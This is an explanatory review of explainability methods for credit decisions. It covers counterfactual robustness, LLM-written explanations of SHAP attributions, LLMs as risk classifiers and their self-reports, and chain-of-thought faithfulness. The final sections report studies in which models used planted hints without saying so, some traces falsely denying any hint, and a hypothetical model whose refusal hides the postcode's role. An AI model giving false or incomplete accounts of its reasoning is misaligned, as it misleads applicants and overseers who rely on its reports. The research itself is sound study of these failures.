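Acting on a counterfactual takes time, and the lender may have a new model by the time the applicant reapplies. A counterfactual chosen for the smallest change is especially likely to fail under a new model, because it puts her just inside the threshold. If retraining moves the example's utilisation coefficient from 0.030 to 0.031, her probability at 37% utilisation becomes 0.205 and she is declined again.

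Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. One of their four datasets, HELOC, contains home-equity credit applications. They trained five neural networks on it. For each network, they generated counterfactuals for 250 applicants whom the network rejected, then tested those counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of the network. The alterations included retraining on resampled data, flipping some labels and changing the architecture.

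Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid only 52% of the time after the networks were altered. Yet averaged over the four datasets, no kind of alteration changed more than 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions. A lender could therefore invalidate about half of its advice with an update that seemed to change almost nothing.

RobX moves each counterfactual towards a past applicant around whom the model's output is high and stable. Its counterfactuals survived essentially every alteration to the model on HELOC, but required changes 2.2 to 3.1 times as large, depending on its settings. Another method, APΔS, allows for small random shifts in a network's parameters. Its counterfactuals survived 95% of the time on HELOC, with smaller changes than Wachter's method required, but only 59% of the time on a breast cancer dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that a robustness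 score means little without a description of the model changes used to measure it.

Lenders also update their models more than once. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) finds that both standard and robust counterfactuals steadily lose validity under continuous change, and proposes repairing them after each update. Repair is less helpful to an applicant who has already spent a year working towards the old target than to one who hasn't started.

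As a legal solution, Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender keep using the old model for that applicant, or promise her the loan if she meets the stated terms by a certain date. The lender would then bear the risk of updating its model, including the risk of lending to someone the new model rates as unsafe. Without such a promise, "you would have been approved at 37%" describes a past decision, but applicants will naturally read it as an offer.

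### Tests with people

User studies have mostly recruited people with no loan at stake. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 online participants rate counterfactuals from a pool of 85, on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give ranges, like the 5% to 41% above, on 236 online workers, nearly all with university degrees. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided on loan requests as if they were the lender, and one group saw three counterfactuals for each request.

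*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) takes more account of the applicant's point of view. Participants compared ways of reversing invented loan refusals, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how much each person minded changing each input. These personal weights could replace the median deviations in the distance formula, so that the search would reflect what the applicant finds hard to change instead of how much each input varies among other people. None of these studies followed real borrowers to see whether the advice got them credit.

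### Counterfactuals from language models

When a language model makes the prediction, a user can ask it what would have changed the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predicting income, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs. They collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked each model for counterfactuals and tested these in a fresh conversation.

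The models' counterfactuals almost always worked, but they changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but it overshot the smallest change that would have worked by 16% to 50% of the full range of the data. Asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. A lender could similarly tell the example applicant that she would have been approved with an unused card, no enquiries and 30 years of credit history. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change instead, the share of counterfactuals that worked on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Telling one model to predict its own decisions as it went along barely helped.

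*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten open models, all well behind today's, edit texts to reverse their own classifications. Size clearly mattered, with success on film reviews rising from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Asking a model to list the decisive words before editing led to smaller edits that matched human judgements better, but didn't consistently make them more likely to reverse the classification. Training can also help: in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models trained on the measured effects of edits to their prompts became substantially better at predicting how such edits would affect their own answers.

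Language models also write advice about decisions that another system made. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules on student aid and public housing. One family had too many assets for public housing and owned a suitable home, either of which ruled it out. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, correctly cited the assets but left out the home, so a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again.

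When several reasons for refusal applied, the strongest commercial models cited enough facts that changing them could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. This measure is lenient because it counts any change to the cited facts that would work, even if the explanation doesn't suggest it. When Arunkumar V told three small models to state exactly what the person should change, following their advice precisely reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time. Including the smallest sufficient change in the prompt raised this to between 30% and 69%.

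Asking another language model whether the stated reasons were correct hardly helped to catch the failures, with an AUC of at most 0.62. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work raised the best judge's AUC to 0.97. A lender has a more reliable check, because it can run the figures from the finished letter through its own decision model and see whether the applicant passes.

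## Explanations that a language model writes from another model's attributions

The language models in Arunkumar V's tests could read the rules behind each refusal. A credit model built from hundreds of decision trees has no such rules, so a lender that wants a prose explanation has to give a language model the reasons. The credit model scores the applicant, an attribution method such as SHAP ranks the inputs, and the lender prompts the language model to write up the top few.

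*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt. The prompt contains the applicant's details, averages for accepted applicants, her probability, the threshold, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The language model has to explain in at most 250 words why the lender refused her, how each of the three inputs contributed, and what she should do next.

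### Where errors enter

The attribution may be unreliable even before the language model explains it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the SHAP ranks of the strongest and weakest inputs were stable, while those of other inputs varied a lot. If a letter gives four reasons, the first is therefore probably more reliable than the fourth.

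Van den Bulck and colleagues also rank inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, so the top three for a refused applicant can include some that counted in her favour. In one of their datasets, a model flags Portuguese pupils for remedial classes if their probability of failing is at least 0.10. For 33% of the flagged pupils they studied, all three top inputs pointed towards passing, so the explanation had to justify the flag using only inputs that counted against it. Two of the language models described strengths as risks, and told pupils who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. A lender can avoid much of this by discarding the favourable inputs before ranking the rest.

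Even a correct list of attributions doesn't determine how an explanation should be worded. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from a group of revolving-credit inputs doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. A language model that writes "your balances were too high" states one of these without evidence.

### One audited narrative

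*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, by Pratama and Tseng, shows how badly the last step, writing the explanation, can fail. Pratama and Tseng used 32,581 public loan applications, of which 22% ended in default, and a classifier that combined four boosted-tree models with a neural network. They computed SHAP values for 100 test applicants and LIME coefficients for 50, rescaled both to a common range and averaged them. They then gave the four largest averages, with their signs, to phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023. They chose phi-2 because it runs on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring service.

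Averaging the SHAP and LIME lists was already questionable. Their top tens shared eight inputs (an overlap of 0.80), but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few inputs. When two lists disagree about order, their average may be one that neither method supports. The top four inputs also carried only 72% of an applicant's total attribution on average, so more than a quarter was left out before phi-2 wrote its explanation.

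The applicant was 34, rented their home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The classifier put the probability of default at 0.94, and the size of the loan contributed about three times as much as any other input. Phi-2's explanation left out the loan size and gave the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans as reasons for the high risk. Three of these four factors, age, income and the venture, had actually lowered the predicted risk. Age was also not among the four inputs Phi-2 had been told to explain.

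US lenders must disclose every principal reason for an adverse action, so omitting the loan amount would probably have made this text unlawful as a notice even if every direction had been right.

Pratama and Tseng audited only this one narrative. It shows that a pipeline with a carefully restricted prompt can produce fluent text that contradicts its input. They say that it cannot establish a failure rate, and it is even weaker evidence of how often current models make this kind of error.

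They suggest that phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the evidence in the prompt, and later tests support this. They also blame the instability of the signs, because income had its more common sign for only 53% of the 100 applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a nearly even split can occur even when every sign is right. SHAP compares each person with an average, so even in the example formula, whose coefficients are fixed, utilisation counts against people above the average and in favour of people below it.

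### Tests on more cases

Language models have little trouble copying a ranking. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked lists of 24 inputs for 500 Lending Club loans, from two classifiers. They found one error in 3,000 outputs, where Claude wrote "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years" in the name of an input. But the models only had to return the names in the order given, which a line of code can do. They did not have to write prose or say whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

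Geng and colleagues then withheld the ranking and asked the language models to name the four inputs that had mattered most, given the borrower's data and predicted probability. On average, between 6% and 23% of the inputs they named were in the true top four, depending on the language model and classifier. Picking at random would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18% to 52%. A language model that doesn't receive the attribution can name factors that generally matter in lending, but it can't reliably identify which ones mattered to a particular classifier.

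Van den Bulck and colleagues tested the whole task, prose included. In late October 2026 they had five models write 100 explanations for each of four datasets. The results for refused applicants in a German credit dataset were:

| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
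| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about six directions wrong in 100 letters with three inputs each. None of the five models was among the strongest available by then, so the best current models may well do better.

Across all four datasets, 86% of the errors about direction were favourable inputs presented as reasons for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. Both sound unfavourable, and GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly. Phi-2 made the same kind of mistake.

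The mistakes can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o-mini tended to name the checking account as the main reason regardless of its SHAP rank. The account was the top input for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the top input correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. Hiding the applicant's sex doesn't fix this, because the error comes from the other inputs. The two most accurate models showed no significant gaps of this kind.

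Lenders still have reasons to use small models, which are cheaper and can run on a lender's own machines, so applicants' details don't have to be sent to another company. Van den Bulck and colleagues warn that these lenders' customers may get less accurate explanations.

### Checking the finished text

A lender can compare a language model's explanation with the list of attributions before sending it to the applicant. Relative to the average applicant, the example applicant's contributions were 1.2 for utilisation, 0.7 for her short credit history and 0.4 for enquiries. Suppose the language model writes: "Your recent enquiries were the main reason for our decision. Your card utilisation also counted against you, while your three years of credit history helped."

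| Input named | On the supplied list? | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | Yes | Correct | Wrong (third, not first) |
| Utilisation | Yes | Correct | Wrong (first, not second) |
| Credit history | Yes | Wrong | Wrong (second, not third) |

The statement about her credit history would be correct if the lender compared her with someone with no credit history. Anyone checking the statement therefore has to use the same reference point as the attribution, and the letter should tell her what it was.

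Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every input named in the text was supplied, that the text gives its direction correctly, and that the input with the largest attribution appears. If the text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. These checks would have blocked phi-2's narrative. Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no further model calls, but that seems optimistic for free prose, because its claims have to be identified before they can be checked.

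Other researchers use a second language model to extract this information, then compare it with the list using ordinary code. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. Ranks are the hardest to extract. If a letter says that one factor had a "slight" effect and another a "minor" one, even a careful reader can't tell which was larger.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) sent the errors back to the writer for correction. Of 100 narratives from an older DeepSeek model, about 30 failed the check. After two revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, three failed. With up to nine revisions, most of the remaining failures were acceptable text that the checker had misread.

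Another version added a critic that assessed only how well the text flowed, and 25 to 28 narratives still failed after two revisions. The critic's suggestions were meant to make the explanations more plausible but made them less faithful. It suggested grouping all the favourable factors together, which scrambled the ranking, and sometimes suggested changing a factor's direction to fit common sense.

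### What a passed check proves

He and Martens state that all of this assumes the attribution is faithful to the classifier. The checks compare the text only with the list of attributions, not with the classifier, so they can't detect an error in the list.

For instance, SHAP values that preserve correlations between inputs can put enquiries on the list even if the lender's formula ignores them. A letter telling the example applicant that her enquiries counted against her would then pass every check, although they had no effect on the probability the classifier gave her. The lender would find this out if it changed the number of enquiries and scored her again.

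A letter can also contain claims that the checks don't cover. One refused applicant in the German data had asked for a 48-month loan. Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter got full marks for values, directions and ranks, and advised the applicant to request a term closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants. Nothing in the prompt showed that the lender would approve an 18-month loan. The lender has to run the new figures through its model to check this advice, as with any counterfactual. The letter also said that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion", which was the language model's guess at why the input mattered.

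A letter can be faithful to the classifier and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A faithful letter would cite the grade and not mention the default, so the applicant would learn that the lender had graded her badly, but not that the default had contributed to the grade. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a letter could describe the model accurately and still be misleading about the decision.

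### Whether prose helps the reader

A template can list reason codes without any of these risks, so the case for using a language model depends on what readers gain from its prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work by Martens and others in which both lay people and experts preferred narratives to the SHAP output and found them easier to understand.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a pre-registered experiment in which 128 people saw explanation charts with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the system by 0.26. The increases were largest among people with the least experience of such charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not objectively measure what participants understood, so the experiment cannot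 establish whether the extra trust was deserved.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose explanations improve readers' performance. The model being explained forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. In one task, the readers estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a prose explanation, a difference that chance could easily explain. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. It did raise confidence overall, and a control with uninformative text suggested that the presence of text had this effect regardless of its content. When the inputs were unlike anything in the forecasting model's training data, readers with the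 prose were less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

Language models may not react as borrowers or loan officers would. But Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve their results.

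## Language models as classifiers, and their own account of which features matter

A lender can also ask a language model to estimate an applicant's risk, without using a separate credit model. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers from 2020 to 2025 on such uses. The lender can then ask the same model which inputs mattered, which takes far less computation than an attribution. Several researchers have tested whether the answers are true.

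### Two ways to get a probability

A language model reads text, so the lender has to turn the record into sentences or a list, such as "Card utilisation: 80%. Recent enquiries: 2. Years of credit history: 3." The prompt contains this text and a description of the task. The model needs no training on the lender's past loans, although the lender can include some of them in the prompt as examples.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to write one. Another way is to ask a multiple-choice question and look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compute the score as P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). If "A", for "will default", has a probability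 of 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so Cruz and colleagues also swap the options and average the two scores. *TabSHAP* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", because relying on a single token makes attributions unstable.

Token probabilities and written estimates can give very different results for the same person. Suppose 70% of similar applicants default. A model trained to pick the right answer does best by always choosing "will default" for them, so it may give that token a probability close to 1, even if it would write 0.70 when asked for a number. Results from Cruz and colleagues fit this explanation. They had 17 models predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Models trained to follow instructions often gave token-based scores near 0 or 1, even when the outcome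 was uncertain. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies was 0.24 with tokens and 0.05 with written numbers. The written numbers ranked people slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.85.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on question-answering datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average probability of the answer was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token-based score or the model's written confidence was better calibrated.

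Written confidence scores have a different weakness, because models use very few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values across a dataset of film reviews, and gave more than half of the reviews exactly 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for deciding which reviews to classify. To reach 98% accuracy, they had to leave almost 40% of the reviews unclassified, because the next lower threshold left out 24% but fell just short of the target.

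Their remedy is to weight each possible digit by its token probability. Suppose a model writes "20", but gave the first digit a 0.6 chance of being 2 and a 0.4 chance of being 1, and the second digit an even chance of being 0 or 5. The weighted value is 10 × 1.6 + 2.5 = 18.5, or 0.185, which would put the applicant below a 0.20 threshold instead of exactly on it. With this method, the film reviews needed only 28% left out. But some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so their customers have to use the written number.

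### Calibration, wording and field order

Researchers usually can't check the predicted probability that an individual borrower will default, because the borrower either defaults or doesn't. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing companies. Each company defaults if its debt payments exceed its resources after a random adjustment, and a short memo describes part of its situation. Since the researchers wrote the rule, they know the exact probability of default given each memo. For one healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, that probability is 0.123.

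Sixteen models received 25 example memos with outcomes, and their probabilities were then scored with a measure that penalises confident mistakes. For the healthcare company, an estimate of 0.20 would have an error of 0.02, while an estimate of 0.01 would have an error of 0.20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average error on the credit task. Half of the models were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text, and these usually gave the best results for their price.

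GPT-5.6 Luna's credit estimates improved with more examples, but on a similar task, predicting whether a journal would accept a paper, its error roughly doubled, from 0.199 to 0.411. A lender therefore can't assume that showing the model more past loans will make its probabilities more accurate.

Language models can also give different forecasts of real events when the same prompt is repeated. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), four models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. Repeating a forecast typically changed it by about two percentage points, enough to move an applicant from 0.19 to 0.21 and across a threshold. DeepSeek was much less stable. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and in a repeated test it switched between the two for 21% of the trials tested. Fitting a curve to known outcomes, as *CredWise* does, corrected much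 of DeepSeek's average error, but this method requires past cases and can't stop the switching.

The order of the inputs can change a language model's answer, though it makes no difference to a credit formula. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order and names of the options, and others in which reordering a table made answers about it less accurate. How the lender turns a record into text also matters. According to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026), an earlier comparison of nine formats found that plain sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" consistently worked best. More elaborate descriptions did worse, including those written by GPT-3, which contained invented details. Changing the template in effect changes the model, so a lender that does this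 should check calibration again.

### Asking the model what its inputs do

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three open language models with LightGBM on Lending Club loans. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, and the language models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67. Combining LightGBM with the best language model gave an AUC of 0.70, lower than LightGBM alone. LightGBM had been trained on over 300,000 past loans and the language models on none, which partly explains the gap.

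The October study also computed SHAP values for all four models. Loan length was LightGBM's third most important input but had almost no influence on the language models. Higher interest rates lowered the language models' predicted chance of repayment, as most bankers would expect, but raised LightGBM's. LightGBM's result may be a side effect of correlation, since riskier loans carry both worse grades and higher rates. A language model can differ from LightGBM and still describe itself accurately, so a better test is to compare what it reports about an input with how its own output responds to that input. All three language models reported that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma-2-9B's SHAP values at high ratios pointed the other way.

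*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025) extended this comparison to every numerical input in three datasets: Polish company bankruptcies, loan repayments, and the expiry of Hong Kong finance workers' licences. Four open models wrote a probability for each case. For 250 sampled cases per dataset, the researchers computed SHAP values and correlated each input's values with its SHAP values. They labelled the input positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. They then gave the model the input's name and asked it to choose one of the same three labels, with or without a short rationale.

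| Model | Average agreement, label only | Average agreement, with rationale | Inputs matched, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 23, then 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21, then 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 14, then 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 11, then 14 |

Choosing labels at random would give 33% agreement. With only 47 inputs, a random guesser would usually match between 10 and 22, so only Gemma clearly did better than guessing. Asking for a rationale raised every model's average, but it added only nine matches out of 188 in total, and agreement fell in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama's average rose without any extra matches because the average weights each dataset equally, regardless of size.

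### What the low agreement means

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models given no task-specific examples can't identify how a feature affects their classifications. But the prompt asked what impact the feature would have on "the classification task", without mentioning the model's own predictions or showing it a case, so a model could reasonably have answered about companies in general. The result shows that a model's general account of a feature often differs from how its estimates respond to that feature, but not that the model would misreport its reasons for a particular refusal.

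The word "positive" may have caused some of the errors. In the bankruptcy data, the positive class is going bankrupt, so an input that protects a company has a negative impact. The prompt states which class is positive, but a small model might still answer "positive" for profits because profits are good. In both examples that AlMarri and colleagues plot, the model labelled a bankruptcy input positive when SHAP showed it to be strongly negative. With rationales, agreement across the four models was 36% for bankruptcies and 40% for expired licences, but 52% for loans, where the positive class is the good outcome. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Asking whether a higher value makes bankruptcy more or less likely would settle the question.

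The SHAP labels are also a doubtful standard. Correlation ignores the size of an effect, so an input that barely moves the probability can still be labelled "negative", and a model that sensibly calls it neutral is marked wrong. If risk is U-shaped, as in the earlier utilisation example, the correlation may be close to zero even though the input matters a lot. To limit costs, AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orderings and five reference points for each case, and they acknowledge that other choices could change the attributions. The loan data still took about 440 model calls per applicant. At 4,800 tokens per prompt, the average for GPT-5.6 Terra's credit prompts in *ProbabilityBench*, that would cost about $4 per applicant at Terra's list price, excluding output.

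On the licence data, Llama had an AUC of 0.439 and Qwen 0.433, both worse than guessing, although AlMarri and colleagues describe performance as consistently above chance. The direction of an input's effect may not mean much when a model predicts this poorly.

All four models date from 2024 and have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so they are small even for open models. The study is a good reason not to put these models' self-descriptions in an adverse action notice, but it is weaker evidence about what language models in general can report.

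### Other models and single decisions

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got better results by giving models preferences that were impossible to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of something such as a flat or a loan. The training data never stated the weights. The researchers used the models' choices in new cases to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense can't explain the result.

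Training the models on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised the correlations for choices the models had never been trained to make, from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the original training could have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences. A model would then be recalling a fact about itself instead of observing how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. An accurate stored description would be useful to a lender, but it might become inaccurate if further training changed the decisions and not the description.

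Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models about single decisions, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. Eight versions of four models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a regression to each model's earlier choices to infer which attribute had driven each new choice. The regression predicted 80% of the new choices, and the attribute the model named matched the one inferred from the regression 61% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the four models, the match ranged from 62% to 85%.

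Some mismatches occur when two attributes matter almost equally. Where the regression's top attribute was furthest ahead of the next, disagreement fell to 11%. In a further test on 314 mismatches, removing only the regression's top attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing only the one given in the model's stated reason changed it in 36%. The stated reasons were therefore often relevant, but the regression was better at identifying what mattered most.

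The answers also varied with how the question was presented. Freedman and Toni changed the order of the attributes and options and repeated each question. Two answers to the same problem agreed on the choice 73% of the time, but on the most important attribute only 62%. An applicant might therefore get a different principal reason if the lender listed her details in another order.

Larger models' explanations seem to mislead less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps other models predict what it will do in a similar case. About 7% of frontier models' explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small open models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and killing four women to save them. It let the men die, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when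 the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to kill four men to save four women, although the numbers were still equal.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had small open models assess real US mortgage applications and give reason codes for refusals. On average, the model and the lender shared 21% to 40% of the codes that either gave. This doesn't make the models' codes unfaithful, because a model may refuse someone for different reasons than the lender did. But when the researchers changed the neighbourhood from mostly White to mostly minority, the models added reasons, most of which the lender had not cited. An applicant who read the added codes would not learn that her neighbourhood had prompted them.

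### Whether the names of the inputs drive the answers

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that a model's self-descriptions come from associations with words such as "cash", "profit" or "liabilities" rather than from the relationships in the data. Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in explanations of another model's decisions, which fits this idea.

AlMarri and colleagues propose replacing the names with neutral labels such as f₁ and f₂, as both a remedy and a test, then translating them back for human readers. They have not reported trying it. It would reveal little with their current prompt, because the model is given only an input's name before describing its impact, and could only guess at the impact of "f₇". Its predictions would also get worse, since a model that has seen no past cases needs the names to know what the numbers mean.

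The test would be more informative if the prompt also contained past cases with outcomes. The model could then learn from these cases that high values of f₇ go with default, and the researchers could check whether its self-description matched how its predictions responded to f₇. They could also swap two column names, so that the column labelled "profit" contained debts. If the predictions followed the data while the self-description still followed the word "profit", that would be strong evidence for their explanation.

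## Chain-of-thought traces, and tests of whether they produced the answer

A language model's general account of which inputs matter is unreliable, so a lender might instead rely on the reasoning trace the model writes before a particular decision. Suppose a lender gives a model the example applicant's details (80% card utilisation, two recent enquiries and three years of credit history), this time with her postcode. The model writes that her utilisation is high and her credit history too short to make up for it, then refuses her. When the lender changes only the postcode and runs the application again, the model writes that three years is a reasonable history and approves her, though neither trace mentions the postcode.

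Whether the first trace explains the refusal depends on how the model used it. Researchers have developed several tests of this since 2023, mostly using exam-style questions rather than loan decisions, and they disagree about what the results prove.

### How an answer can depend on a trace or bypass it

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. When it writes "refuse", its input includes both the application and its own trace. If the trace includes "her debts take up 52% of her income", the model can use that figure without working it out again. This helps with hard problems, because a model can carry out only a limited number of steps per token and has to write down intermediate results to go further. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay from 2024, points out that models don't normally get the same benefit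 from writing a long row of dots, so the content of the trace must account for some of the benefit.

But the application remains part of the input, so the model can also use it directly and bypass the trace. In an easy case, its answer may already be fixed before it writes the first word. Researchers can sometimes predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at that point. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, compare this with a person who has to show their work for 4 + 7. The person remembers the answer, then writes steps that justify it but did not produce it.

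### False, incomplete and idle traces

A trace is false if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. In the example, "her postcode played no part" would be false. A trace is incomplete if its contents are correct but it leaves out something that mattered. A trace that mentioned only the applicant's high utilisation would be incomplete if her postcode also counted against her. A trace is idle, meaning it has no causal effect, if the model would have given the same answer whatever the trace contained.

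A trace can have one of these faults without the others. The steps someone writes down for 4 + 7 are idle but may be accurate. The trace in the example might have caused the refusal and still be incomplete, if the postcode influenced what the model wrote about her credit history.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation correctly describes the model's reasoning) and causal faithfulness (whether the model needed the explanation to reach its answer). They expect traces to become idle more often as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, so they want tests of accuracy that don't depend on causal effect. Lenders have a similar interest because Regulation B requires them to describe the factors they actually considered. An idle trace might do this well, but an incomplete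 one might not.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, look for cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published an influential test of this kind in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by example questions whose options had been reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36%. Their traces justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

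In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had been trained to reason at length. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Some traces are false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

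Smaller models do even worse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in the preprint of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in science and general-knowledge questions for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the traces that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

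Such a failure proves that the trace left out something that changed the answer, provided the researchers have ruled out chance. A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question might have switched without the hint. The failure doesn't prove that the reasons in the trace are false or that the trace had no effect on the answer. A pass proves even less, because it shows only that the trace included one factor the researchers planted. The trace may still omit others that they didn't test.

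The test also works only on models that follow the hints. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This offers a lender little reassurance, since a model that ignores a professor's opinion on a science question may still respond to a postcode.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

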